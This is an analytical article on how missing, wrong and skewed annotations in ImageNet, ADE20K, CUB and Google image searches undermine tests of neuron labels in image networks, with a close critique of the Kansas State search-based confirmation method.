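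| Audit | Images that people looked at | Share showing several classes |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 | 14.9% of all 50,000 |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440, all flagged by a model | 11.0% |
| Kisel and colleagues (2026) | 31,250 | 37.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% |

Much of this spread comes from how closely people looked. Volkov's annotators began by marking every visible object and were soon zooming in on things a few dozen pixels across, such as the wheels of a minivan far below a balloon. The results then depended on each annotator's patience, so the team decided to mark only objects that stand out on first viewing. Even the new annotations therefore omit small objects on purpose, and a neuron that detects distant wheels will still seem to respond in error to some of those images.

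The audits also disagree about individual pictures. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 57.2% of the validation images had reviews from more than one earlier study. All of an image's reviewers gave the same answer for only 33% of the set.

### What these numbers do to a perfect neuron

Volkov and colleagues report how many images show two, three, four, five, and six or more classes. These counts add up to at least 80,000 correct pairs of image and class. The original record has 50,000 entries, of which about 44,000 are right, so at least 36,000 correct pairs are missing, or 45% of a complete record. Some of these are second names for one object (every agaric is also a mushroom, and ImageNet has a class for each), but a test of a neuron label treats them like the other missing pairs.

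If 1,000 perfect neurons, one for each class, were tested against the original record, their average target rate would be 88%. Pooled over all classes, their match rate would be only about 55% and their IoU about 0.51. Their average AUC would be 0.94, because missing annotations barely affect AUC when concepts are this rare. A match rate of 55% on ImageNet could therefore come from a mediocre neuron label or a perfect one. The average also hides large differences between classes, since car wheels appear in many photographs from other classes and triceratopses presumably don't.

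The newer sets built on ImageNet's classes are not clearly more accurate. Volkov and colleagues counted how often two strong models agreed on an answer that contradicted the annotation. On six derived sets this happened 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on the re-annotated ImageNet, which they interpret as inherited and amplified error. But part of the gap may arise because the re-annotated ImageNet accepts any of several classes, while the derived sets accept only one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) similarly attributes models' lower accuracy on ImageNetV2, a replica of the validation set, to images with several valid classes.

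### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Error in the record | Score that suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Domestic ferrets under "black-footed ferret" | False annotation, and a missing one if the right class exists | Target rate of the recorded class |
| Missing second object | A monitor in a "desktop computer" photograph | Missing annotation | Match rate of the second class |
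| Overlapping or ambiguous classes | "Sunglasses" and "sunglass" | Missing annotation under each name | Match rate of both |
| Inconsistent level of naming | "Palm tree" in one image, "tree" in another | Missing annotation under the broader name | Match rate of the broader name |
| Duplicates | One photograph under two classes | Missing or false annotation | Either rate, slightly |

IoU and correlation fall in all five cases, since both respond to either kind of error.

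Wrong annotations are rare on average but cluster in classes that ordinary people can't tell apart. For *Flaws of ImageNet*, an expert checked four classes from the weasel family. The annotation was right for 68% of the photographs annotated as mink, 44% for weasel, 32% for polecat and 2% for black-footed ferret, which is one photograph out of 50. Another 40 of those 50 show domestic ferrets, which have no class. A neuron that detects black-footed ferrets perfectly would have a target rate of 2% and a correlation of about 0.14 for its correct label. The wrong label "black-footed ferret" would have a target rate of 80% for a neuron that detects domestic ferrets, and a correlation of about 0.70 even after counting the domestic ferrets annotated as polecats and weasels.

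An entire class can be mislabelled. All 50 ImageNet validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks, and ImageNet has no kayak class. Testing on these images would support the label "canoe" for a neuron that detects kayaks, while a neuron that detects actual canoes would have a target rate of zero. The training images labelled "canoe" do include canoes, so even a network that learned the class properly could fail this test.

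Overlapping classes split one concept between two names. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs under it show ordinary sunglasses, just like those under "sunglasses". A perfect sunglasses neuron fires on all 100 images in the two classes, so the match rate is 50% whichever name a researcher picks. Merging the classes fixes this, but partial overlap is harder to handle. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) discusses "tusker", an animal with tusks, which covers all African elephants and some Indian ones. Any African elephant can correctly be labelled "tusker", but some tuskers are boars. Kisel and colleagues sorted 151 classes into 48 groups with such problems, including parts and wholes such as "space bar" and "computer keyboard".

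Correct annotations can still cause problems if they are too specific or vary in how specific they are. Dog breeds make up more than 10% of ImageNet, but no image is annotated simply as "dog". A neuron that fires on every dog therefore fires on more than 5,000 validation images, and no single breed can give it a match rate above 1%. To test the label "dog", researchers have to combine the breeds, which they can do with WordNet. Combining classes is harder when annotators mix specific and broad classes within one set, because nobody then knows which images in the specific class are missing from the broad one. To avoid this problem, Volkov and colleagues had annotators choose the most specific class and added the broader ones automatically.

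Duplicates are the smallest of these problems. Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of identical images within the validation set, each pair under two different classes. A neuron must give both copies the same activation, so it can't match both labels. Another 797 validation images also occur in the training set under a different class, so the network was trained on a different label for the same picture. Near-duplicates can also make a class unrepresentative. Of the 50 "planetarium" images, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires, so a high target rate may be weak evidence of how a neuron responds to planetariums elsewhere.

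### A monitor on a desk

A photograph may show a monitor but be annotated "desktop computer", with no entry for "monitor". A neuron that is labelled "monitor" and detects monitors perfectly will correctly fire on this photograph. But because the "monitor" annotation is missing, the photograph counts as a non-target image and the firing counts as a mistake.

Beyer and colleagues found monitors in 87% of the "desktop computer" photographs they analysed, and keyboards in 78%. Suppose that 43 of the 50 photographs in that class show a monitor, as do all 50 in the "monitor" class, and that no other photographs do. The neuron would fire on 93 images, but only 50 of them would count as correct.

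| Score for the label "monitor" | Complete record | ImageNet's record |
|---|---|---|
| Target rate | 100% | 100% |
| Match rate | 100% | 54% |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.9996) |

For the same neuron, the wrong label "desktop computer" has an IoU of 0.43. The right label still scores higher, but only by 0.11, whereas with complete annotations the gap would be 0.57. Photographs of keyboards, mice and desks would lower the match rate further, because many of them surely show monitors too.

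A worse neuron can also score better against ImageNet's record. Suppose a second neuron fires only on the 50 photographs under "monitor" and ignores the 43 monitors under "desktop computer". It misses nearly half of all monitors but gets a perfect score on every measure. Training pushes a network's output neurons towards this behaviour, because it teaches them to reproduce the recorded class. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the classes present would match the record on 29.9% of "desktop computer" photographs. Two strong networks matched it on 71.1%, so they must have picked up hints about which query had fetched the picture.

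### ADE20K and the rest of Broden

ADE20K supplies much of Broden, the merged image set used by Network Dissection. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Image Segmentation in Real-Time* (2020), a single expert outlined the objects and their parts in about 25,000 images and named them freely, using almost 2,700 names. An average image contains 19.5 outlined objects from 10.5 classes. Unlabelled second objects are therefore much less of a problem than in ImageNet.

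To test consistency, the expert annotated 61 images again after six months. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) reports that 82.4% of the pixels got the same name both times. Another 6.0% got a different name, as when a big car was labelled "car" the first time and "truck" the second. The remaining 11.6% differed because the expert drew outlines differently or marked an object in only one of the two rounds.

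This is respectable for such detailed work, but it can't be converted into an error rate for neuron labels. An annotator who always overlooks the same kind of object will agree with themselves perfectly. Pixel agreement also gives most weight to large regions such as walls and sky. If a crosswalk fills 1% of a street scene and the expert omits it the second time, pixel agreement for that image drops by one percentage point, but the image-level annotation for "crosswalk" changes from yes to no.

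A missing label in ADE20K is weak evidence that an object is absent. The dataset uses almost 2,700 names but only about ten per image, so over 99% of the names are blank for a typical image. The expert who labelled the images didn't check each one for every name, so a blank can mean that the object is absent, that it was too small to label, or that it appears under another name. The dataset's makers also note that the expert probably labelled some images more thoroughly than others. These gaps are presumably why the Kansas State researchers added annotations to 1,050 ADE20K images when they used the set to check neuron labels.

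Names are easier to correct than missing objects, because the outlines already exist. For *Renovating Names in Open-Vocabulary Segmentation Benchmarks* (2024), five people verified the name of every outlined segment in ADE20K's validation set, with a model proposing the most likely alternatives. Checking names this way can change "tree" to "palm tree", but it can't add a tree that nobody outlined.

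Similar consistency checks for Broden's other sources, such as Pascal-Context and OpenSurfaces, are hard to find. Merging the sources also creates a naming problem, because two teams may define "car" and "truck" differently.

### Bird attributes in CUB

Unlike ADE20K, which leaves blanks, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) has an explicit entry for each of 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, in its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) explains that these entries are noisy because a single crowd worker without birding expertise supplied each one, and because many attributes are nearly the same. For the same species, some workers call the belly red and others call it rufous, a reddish brown.

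Researchers usually correct the annotations by majority vote within each species. If more than half of a species' photographs are annotated with an attribute, all of them get it, and otherwise none do. Researchers then drop attributes that fewer than 10 species have, which leaves 112. This keeps the base rate of each attribute at roughly 5% or more, so scattered false annotations do less harm than in ImageNet. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the raw annotations as too noisy to use and reports that voting improves performance, but warns that it can make a model less fair.

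Voting removes random slips but introduces systematic errors. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) distinguishes two ways the species record can contradict the record for a single photograph. Suppose a species has 60 photographs, and only the males have red bellies. If 35 photographs show males, the vote gives all 60 a red belly, and 25 of those annotations are false. If 28 show males, the vote gives none of them a red belly, and 28 annotations are missing. A species can also end up with no belly colour if workers split evenly between "red" and "rufous" and neither reaches half.

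After the vote, the record for "black wings" is a list of species, which creates another problem for testing neuron labels. A neuron that recognised those species by their heads would match the record as well as a neuron that responded to black wings, and would match it better on photographs where the wings are out of view. Testing against the voted record can't distinguish the two neurons, however many images are used.

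Recent experiments measure how much such errors matter when a network learns from them. They use concept bottleneck models, in which each neuron in one layer is labelled in advance with one attribute and trained to match it. The network must then name the species from those attributes alone. Wrong annotations therefore change the neuron itself as well as its measured score. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped a random share of CUB's attribute annotations before training.

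| Share flipped | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

With 40% of the annotations flipped, species accuracy was 4.0% and attribute accuracy averaged 85.4%. About 23% of the attributes accounted for most of the loss in attribute accuracy, with an accuracy of 39.6% against 98.6% for the others. The team suspects that rare attributes become harder to learn. This is consistent with the effect of flipping on rare attributes, since an attribute present in 5% of the images would be annotated as present in 41% of them.

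The harm from wrong annotations also depends on the training method. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped between 10% and 40% of the annotations and found that models trained with another objective were much more resilient, and in some cases largely unaffected. But both experiments flipped annotations at random. The confusion between red and rufous follows the birds' appearance, so a network can learn it as if it were a real distinction, and neither experiment measured the harm from that.

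## What happens when the test images come from a search engine?

ImageNet's makers also collected photographs through search engines, but they then paid people to check them. Dalal and colleagues at Kansas State skip that check. To test the neuron label "cross_walk", they search Google Images for the word and count every result as showing a crosswalk. This is cheap and works for any label, including ones that no curated set covers. But without the check, nobody knows how many of the target images show the concept, or how many of the non-target images also do.

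### From ten scenes to a confirmed label

The group published this method in 2024 and extended the study in 2026. The steps are as follows:

1. The team trains an image network on 6,187 ADE20K photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, building facades, conference rooms, dining rooms, highways, kitchens, living rooms, skyscrapers and streets. Of the six designs they tried, they kept ResNet50V2, which named the right scene for 86% of the validation images. The next best managed 54%.
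2. The team's logic program labels each of the 64 neurons in a late layer by comparing the ADE20K images that reach at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation with those that reach at most 20%. Fourteen neurons never respond to any image, which leaves 50.
3. For each label, a browser extension downloads up to 200 of the first Google Images results. Some labels are pairs, such as "mountain, bushes", and the search then uses both words.
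4. The team runs 80% of the downloaded pictures through the network. If the neuron fires on at least 80% of the pictures for its own label, they call the label "confirmed", however often the neuron fires on other pictures.
5. They use the remaining 20% for a statistical test of whether the neuron responds more strongly to pictures for its own label than to pictures for the other labels.

Twenty of the 50 neurons passed the fourth step, and 19 of those passed the fifth. The team concedes that the 80% threshold is "somewhat arbitrary".

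The 2026 paper is unclear about how strongly a neuron must respond to count as firing. Its table captions give a threshold of 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, while the text has only the word "activates". A later table shows that the threshold behind the confirmed labels must be zero, so even the faintest response counts. It repeats the figures for neuron 0, labelled "building", in the columns for any activation above zero: 89.0% of target images and 72.3% of non-target images. Only 2.3% of the non-target images exceed 60% of the maximum, so 72.3% of them can't exceed 80%. The Kansas State rates below use the zero threshold unless another is given.

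A higher threshold would change the results a lot. For neuron 1, the crosswalk neuron, the non-target rate falls from 28% at a threshold of zero to 0.5% at 60% of the maximum. The table has no target rates for the higher thresholds, so we can't tell how many crosswalk pictures would still make the neuron fire.

### Neuron 1 and its crosswalks

The search for "cross_walk" produced 233 pictures, somewhat more than the stated limit. The team used 186 of them in the confirmation step, and neuron 1 fired on 165 (88.7%). It also fired on 28.9% of the pictures fetched for other labels. It fired on 43 (91.5%) of the 47 "cross_walk" pictures held back for the statistical test.

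With only 47 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for that last figure runs from about 80% to 97%, so the true rate could be right at the threshold. The interval accounts only for chance in which pictures ended up in the held-out fifth. Any fault in the search would affect that fifth and the remaining pictures equally, because they all came from the same search.

The failures that Dalal and colleagues show are mostly computer-generated pictures, unlike the photographs in ADE20K. One other picture shows mostly sky, with a sign as the only hint of a crosswalk, so its annotation is false and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. But a drawing of a crosswalk does contain a crosswalk, and the neuron missed it. Whether such a miss should count against the neuron's label depends on what the label is for. The team trained the network on photographs of scenes, and somebody who only cares about photographs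 could reasonably leave drawings out of the test.

The results on non-target images look much worse. The held-out set for all 20 confirmed neurons has 713 pictures, of which about 666 are non-target images for "cross_walk". Neuron 1 fired on roughly 193 of those as well as on the 43 target images, so its match rate is only about 18%. The team's examples of these apparent mistakes come from searches for "central_reservation", "road and car" and "fire_hydrant", and they suggest that other road elements may have triggered the neuron. Some of these pictures may also contain crosswalks. The true match rate could be close to 18% or several times higher, and finding out would require checking all 193 pictures.

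### A significant result can still be a weak one

For the last step, the team uses the Mann–Whitney U test. Dividing U by the number of pairs of target and non-target images gives the AUC. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the neuron responded equally to both groups.

The published z-scores can be converted back into approximate AUC values. When many pictures have an activation of exactly zero, the AUC value depends on how the team adjusted for ties, so two of the rows give a range.

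| Neuron and label | Target rate, held-out | Non-target rate, held-out | p-value | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cross_walk | 91.5% | 28.9% | below 0.00001 | 0.83–0.89 |
| 3, night_table | 100% | 55.7% | below 0.00001 | 0.81–0.82 |
| 43, central_reservation | 97.5% | 85.4% | below 0.00001 | 0.78 |
| 18, slope | 91.4% | 68.9% | 0.021 | 0.60 |
| 0, building | 81.0% | 73.4% | 0.0995 | 0.56 |

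"Slope" passes and "building" fails, but their results are close. With about 40 target images and 670 others, an AUC of roughly 0.58 gives a p-value below 0.05. A neuron can therefore pass if an image from its own search activates it more strongly than an image from another search 58% of the time. Most people would not describe such a neuron as detecting slopes. The test shows that the activations are related to the search word, but it provides very little evidence of how well the word describes them.

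### Nobody checked the non-target images

An image counts as non-target for "building" if it came from a search for some other word. The 2026 paper describes the non-target images in its error-margin study as not containing the target, but it reports collecting them the same way, by searching for other labels.

Neuron 0's held-out test visibly mislabels some images. It has 671 non-target images by the paper's way of counting, but 123 of them came from searches for "skyscraper" or "edifice, skyscraper", and a skyscraper is a building. (Two neurons share the label "skyscraper", so some pictures may appear twice.) Another 150 came from searches for crosswalks, roads, cars on roads and highway median strips, and many of those must have buildings in the background.

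The result for "building" depends on what the 273 doubtful pictures show, which nobody recorded. Neuron 0 fired on about 492 of the 671 images. If all the doubtful pictures show buildings and the neuron fired on every one, moving them to the target side would raise the target rate from 81% to 97% and lower the non-target rate from 73% to 55%, and the label would easily pass. If the neuron instead fired on them only as often as on the rest, moving them would give rates of 74% and 73%, and the gap would nearly disappear. Even in the most favourable case, the neuron fires on more than half of the remaining pictures, which come from searches for things like bathroom fittings, saucepans and mountains. Correcting the labels might make the p-value significant, but it wouldn't make the neuron a good building detector.

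The same problem arises with labels that the language model GPT-4 proposed from ADE20K's lists of objects. These included "Street Scene", "Urban Street Scene", "Outdoor Urban Scene" and "Cityscape". The pictures fetched for each of these labels count as non-target for the other three, although most of them surely fit all four. Likewise, pictures fetched for "Bathroom" count as non-target for "Bathroom Interior", and vice versa. The paper counts neuron 31, "Urban Street Scene", as a failure with a p-value of 0.164, but the neuron's z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, so the failure may just be due to a misplaced decimal point.

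### Several labels pass for one neuron

A confirmed label is not strong evidence for that exact label, because many other labels for the same neuron can also be confirmed, as neuron 3 shows. The labels in the next table came from the logic program, GPT-4, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on pictures and their captions to match neurons with common English words.

| Search for neuron 3 | Source of the label | Target rate | Non-target rate |
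|---|---|---|---|
| night_table | logic program, first choice | 90.4% | 56.7% |
| dresser | CLIP-Dissect | 95.3% | 66.2% |
| bedroom | GPT-4 | 97.6% | 63.0% |
| pillow | logic program, among its top three | 98.2% | 61.3% |

The logic program's first choice has the lowest target rate, but all four labels are above the 80% line, probably because pictures of night tables, dressers and pillows tend to show bedrooms. A neuron that responded to bedrooms in general would pass all four tests, and so might one that responded to beds. The non-target rates don't help us choose between the labels either, because each method's non-target images come from its own list of search words.

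The 80% rule is even less selective for a neuron that fires on nearly everything. Neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation", also passes the rule for "highways" (100%), "Outdoor Urban Scene" (91.4%) and "mountain" (99.4%). It fires on 88.5% of the pictures fetched for words other than "mountain", so almost any word would have passed.

The rule can also reject a label for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. The logic program labelled neuron 20 "fire_hydrant", but the neuron fired on only 5.7% of the pictures from that search, less often than on the non-target images. It fired on 68.9% of the pictures for GPT-4's label, "Street Scene". ADE20K photographs show hydrants as small objects in a street, while a search for "fire hydrant" probably returns many close-ups in which the hydrant fills the frame. A neuron that responds to streets would look like a hydrant detector in ADE20K but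 rarely fire on Google's close-ups. The test was right to reject "fire_hydrant" as a description of what excites the neuron, but the low score doesn't mean the neuron is uninterpretable, because the search changed the setting along with the object. Neuron 6 shows the same pattern, firing on 16.0% of the pictures for "dishcloth, toaster" and 86.6% for "Kitchen".

### The replication on five sets of scenes

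In 2025, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated the procedure with an automated pipeline in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*. Two of the three had also worked on the original, so this isn't an independent replication. The team trained a new network on the original ten scenes, and also trained networks on four new selections of scenes. For each label, they downloaded 100 pictures and used 80 to confirm the label and 20 for the statistical test.

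| Scene set | Scenes | ADE20K images | Validation accuracy | Labels that passed both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as original) | 10 | 6,187 | 87.5% | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 983 | 75.0% | 17 |
| 3 | 10 | 676 | 89.1% | 15 |
| 4 (sets 1–3 together) | 30 | 7,846 | 79.1% | 19 |
| 5 (set 4 and 20 more scenes) | 50 | 8,741 | 76.9% | 7 |

The original figure was 19, so the first four sets are in the same range. In the fifth set, only eight neurons reached the 80% threshold in the first place. Akkamahadevi and colleagues suspect that the extra scenes had too few training images and that neurons began to respond to several kinds of scene.

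These counts make the method look somewhat better than it is. Ten of the 17 successful neurons in set 2 have the label "Mountain", so the set yielded only eight different labels. Nine of its ten scene types are interiors, such as offices, attics and corridors, and the tenth is snowy mountains. Any neuron that distinguishes outdoors from indoors, or snow from carpet, will look like a mountain neuron in this set. The Google test does little to correct this, because most of the other search words for the set are also indoor objects, such as billiard tables, night tables and televisions.

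The statistical test caught a label that the 80% rule alone would have confirmed. Neuron 13 in set 2, labelled "Counter and Bulletin board", fired on nearly all images, whether target (97.5%) or non-target (96.9%). On the held-out images, the rates were 100% and 97.0%, and the p-value was 0.68, so the team rejected the label.

However, a high non-target rate is not enough reason to reject a neuron. In the same set, neuron 54 fired on all its held-out mountain pictures and on 90.7% of the others, but its p-value was below 0.00000001 and the implied AUC is about 0.9. The neuron evidently responds weakly to nearly everything and much more strongly to mountains, but this difference is lost when every activation above zero counts as firing.

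The held-out samples are small. Even if a neuron fires on 20 pictures out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its firing rate goes down to about 84%. Neuron 22 was labelled "skyscraper" in the original network but "Bus and Autobus" in the new one, which the researchers attribute to randomness in training and to the labelling method's sensitivity to small changes in activation. Neurons with the same number in two separately trained networks need not have anything in common, so the change is less worrying than it may seem.

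In the replication, the procedure produced similar numbers of passing labels on several sets of scenes. This can't show that the labels are right, because every run used the search word as the annotation and left the non-target images unchecked.

### How pure are search results?

The published measurements of purity are old and not encouraging. Schroff, Criminisi and Zisserman (2011), in *Harvesting Image Databases from the Web*, developed a way to extract usable image sets from web searches. Their method searches for a word such as "penguin", downloads the pages it finds, reranks the images using the surrounding text, and uses the top-ranked ones as imperfect training data. Chen's (2013) class slides on the paper, which share its title, give the average precision of Google's raw results as 39%. *Image Search Reranking* (2014) repeats this figure and adds that precision was as low as 32%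 for "shark".

If purity were still 39%, the Kansas State test would reject neurons that fire on every true example of their label. A neuron that fires on every crosswalk and on 29% of all other pictures, roughly as neuron 1 does, would have a measured target rate of 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.29, or 57%, by the earlier formula. That is far below the 80% threshold.

The formula can also give a minimum purity for a search, meaning the share of its results that really show the target. Neuron 1's measured target rate was 88.7%, and its true target rate can't exceed 100%. If the wrong pictures in its search made it fire as often as other non-target images did, at least 84% of the results must have shown crosswalks. For neuron 41, "open_fireplace, coffee_table", the same calculation gives at least 86%. But that assumption is generous, because the wrong pictures in a search for crosswalks are probably of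 streets, which may excite the neuron more than a picture of a soap dispenser does. If it fired on 60% of them, a purity of 72% would explain the result. Either way, these searches were much cleaner than the ones from 2011. This estimate exists only for labels with high target rates, though, so when a label failed, the fault may lie with the neuron or with the search.

Searches for ambiguous words often return the wrong images. *Semantic Image Search for Robotic Applications* (2020) searched Google for kitchen objects and found that about 42% of the first 19 results for "glass" came from another domain. A neuron that responded to every drinking glass and nothing else would have a target rate of about 58% on those results. Its label would fall below the 80% threshold only because the word has other meanings.

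Purity also depends on who is judging. In the same study, people decided which pictures fitted each category, and the researchers compared Google's results with those of their own method. The new method did better for most categories, but for "milk" most people agreed more with Google. For "apple", one person's clear preference for Google's results reversed the overall comparison. A single purity figure can hide such disagreements, since it is calculated as if the boundary of the concept were settled.

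### Correct pictures can still be a skewed sample

Even if every picture in a search for "ophthalmologist" shows an eye doctor, the sample may contain far too many men, or too few people from some parts of the world. A neuron that responds to men can then be mistaken for one that responds to eye doctors.

*Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* gives figures that show how easily this could happen. The proportion of men was 84% in pictures from the image generator Grok-2, 79% for DALL·E 3, 57% for Midjourney and 54% for Firefly. Under the Kansas State rule, a neuron that fires on every man and on no women would have the label "ophthalmologist" confirmed on Grok-2's pictures. The label would fail by one percentage point on DALL·E 3's pictures and fail clearly on the other two sets. These results could occur even if all four sets had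 a purity of 100%.

Those percentages are for generators. The search engines in the study differed much less from one another, and only the racial mix of their results varied significantly. Collecting pictures from a second search engine may therefore do little to correct a skew in gender or age, because both engines may share it. Checking every annotation wouldn't remove the skew either, since each picture is labelled correctly. To show that a neuron responds to men rather than to eye doctors, the test needs enough pictures of female eye doctors and of men in other jobs.

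### AI-generated pictures in the results

The group posted a first version of its crosswalk study in 2023, so the computer-generated pictures that neuron 1 missed were probably ordinary drawings and renderings. A search repeated now would probably return more AI-generated pictures, which can look like photographs.

It is uncertain how many more AI-generated images search engines now return. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024) reports that in October 2024 a user of X posted a screenshot of a Google search for "baby peacock" in which only four of the 15 pictures were real. PetaPixel also found several AI images in its own search. But people share screenshots like this because they are striking, so the example is weak evidence about an average query.

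Systematic counts exist for other services. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 search results on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About 25% of the results on TikTok and 5% on Instagram were AI-generated, and over 80% of this imagery was meant to look photographic. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), the photographer Robert Kneschke counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5% of the total. By April 2025 there were 313 million, nearly half. A comparable count for Google Images is hard to find, and the shares on TikTok and Instagram differ too much to support a guess.

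The pictures at the top of the results matter most for neuron tests, because researchers download the first 100 or 200. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) reports that models that match pictures to a text query tended to rank AI-generated images above real ones, even though the AI images didn't fit the query any better. The experiments used a benchmark built for the purpose, so they don't show that Google's ranking has the same bias.

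An AI-generated picture that plainly shows a crosswalk is correctly labelled "crosswalk", but the label is false if the generator gets the object wrong. 404 Media's *Google serves AI generated images of mushrooms putting foragers at risk* describes a search for the shaggy ink cap in which the first image in the box above the results was AI-generated and looked nothing like the real fungus. A good shaggy-ink-cap neuron should stay inactive on that picture, but a neuron test would count this as a miss. Only someone who knows the species would notice the error, so it is as hard to catch as ImageNet's misidentified ferrets.

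A researcher may also want to leave out generated pictures, for instance to find out how a neuron behaves on photographs, but sorting them by eye no longer works well. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judged sets of 20 pictures, mostly simple portraits, and were right 54% of the time. That test used deliberately difficult cases, but Das reports a matching figure for new generators in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, where US adults recognised pictures from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time and those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

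Software can catch some AI-generated images, but not all. Google's SynthID Detector looks for an invisible watermark that Google and some other companies, including OpenAI, put into the images their products make, so it can't find pictures from generators that don't use the watermark. It can also flag real photos by mistake. In October 2026 the fact-checking organisation Full Fact found five apparently genuine pictures, all posted by politicians or their staff, that the tool described as made or edited with AI. Google then changed the tool to answer "Unsure" for those five. The search engine DuckDuckGo has a setting that hides AI images, but according to KnowTechie, it relies on hand-made blocklists and the company admits it won't catch everything. Image sets downloaded with the filter on will contain fewer generated pictures, and those that remain will come from sites not yet on the blocklists.

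## Does the wording of the search query matter?

Dalal and colleagues tested each neuron label with one search, so each result depended on the images that a single phrase returned. Their tables contain some accidental repeats, in which they tested one neuron on two searches for the same word or for near-synonyms. The target rates in these repeats mostly differ by less than ten points, but that is enough to move a label across the 80% line. All the Kansas State rates below use a threshold of zero.

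### One phrase finds one slice of a concept

According to *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018), Google returned a picture if the query appeared in the surrounding text, the filename or information from the website's owner. That description may be out of date, but it shows why the wording matters. A search for "crosswalk" finds pictures from people who used that word, and can miss pictures of the same thing from people who called it something else.

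British writers, for instance, say "zebra crossing", and British crossings often have flashing amber globes on striped poles, which an American sample would lack. The Kansas State label "central_reservation" is also a British term, and on an American website those words are more likely to refer to hotel bookings.

Some words have several meanings, so a query may need an extra word to make the intended one clear, as in "jay bird". The Kansas State team tested neuron 17 with pictures from a search for "stem", which may well have returned science lessons (STEM) as well as plants. The neuron fired on 31% of those 133 pictures and on 32% of the others. We don't know how many of the 133 showed a plant stem, so we can't tell whether the label is wrong or the search returned the wrong pictures.

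The search phrase also affects the style of the pictures. Shops sell night tables, so a search for "night table" will tend to find the object on its own, often on a white background, as will a search for "fire hydrant". A search for an activity, such as "crossing the street", is more likely to find posed stock photographs.

Labels that aren't concrete nouns are even riskier. *Limitations of Cross-Lingual Learning from Image Search* (2017) tried to learn translations by comparing image search results for words in different languages. The method worked poorly for verbs and adjectives because their results varied widely and often showed things merely associated with the word. CLIP-Dissect labelled neuron 17 with an adjective, "furnished", and the neuron fired on 62% of the pictures from a search for that word. It fired on 94% of the pictures for GPT-4's label, "Dining Room".

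The same words can also produce different pictures on different search engines. *Retrieve, Caption, Generate* (2021) reports that on Google, "sports+fan+watch" returned fans watching a game, while on Bing and DuckDuckGo it returned wristwatches. Those two engines also ignored most of the keywords in the sample of queries tried. Ignored keywords matter for the Kansas State labels that consist of two things, such as "teapot, saucepan", because a picture of a teapot alone would still count as a target image. These examples don't show how far a change of wording typically moves a target rate.

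### How ImageNet's makers widened their queries

ImageNet's makers had a practical reason to use many phrasings. Search engines returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, and only about 10% of the results were right on average. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, wanted 500 to 1,000 good pictures per category, so they needed about 10,000 candidates. They widened each search in three ways:

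- They searched for every synonym that WordNet lists for the category.
- They added the name of a broader category if it appeared in WordNet's definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a small, slender dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound".
- They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using versions of WordNet in those languages.

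They then removed duplicates within each category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) used the same method to collect extra images for the validation and test sets.

Adding a broader term to the query makes an ambiguous word clearer, but adding synonyms or translations can bring in new meanings. That risk was acceptable for ImageNet because people rejected the wrong pictures afterwards. In a neuron test without that check, a badly chosen synonym adds false annotations.

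Pictures found through synonyms also tend to be too alike, according to *Exploiting Web Images for Dataset Construction* (2016) and *Towards Automatic Construction of Diverse, High-quality Image Dataset* (2017). The 2017 paper instead takes modifiers from a large collection of phrases and adds them to the original word. For a crosswalk, the searches might be "snowy crosswalk" or "school crosswalk". Synonyms are better for checking whether a result depends on one particular word, and modifiers for checking whether it holds in other settings.

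### The same word, searched twice

CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 both labelled neuron 33 "bathroom", and Dalal and colleagues tested the label once for each method. The neuron fired on 121 of 150 pictures (80.7%) in the CLIP-Dissect test and on 122 of 164 (74.4%) in the GPT-4 test. The label was therefore confirmed in the first test but not in the second.

Chance alone could easily produce this gap of 6.3 percentage points. Suppose both sets are random samples of bathroom pictures, and the neuron fires on 77.4% of all such pictures, the average over the two sets. The standard error of the gap is then

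√[0.774 × 0.226 × (1/150 + 1/164)] = 4.7 percentage points,

and a gap of at least 6.3 points would occur about 18% of the time. This assumes that the two sets have no pictures in common. If half the pictures were the same, the standard error would be about 3.4 points and the chance about 7%, which is still not remarkable.

The label passed the first test because the neuron fired on 121 of the 150 pictures, one more than the 120 (80%) needed. The team had kept back another 38 pictures from the same search for its statistical test, and the neuron fired on 27 of them (71%). The rate over all 188 pictures is 78.7%, so the label would have failed if the team had used them all in the first test.

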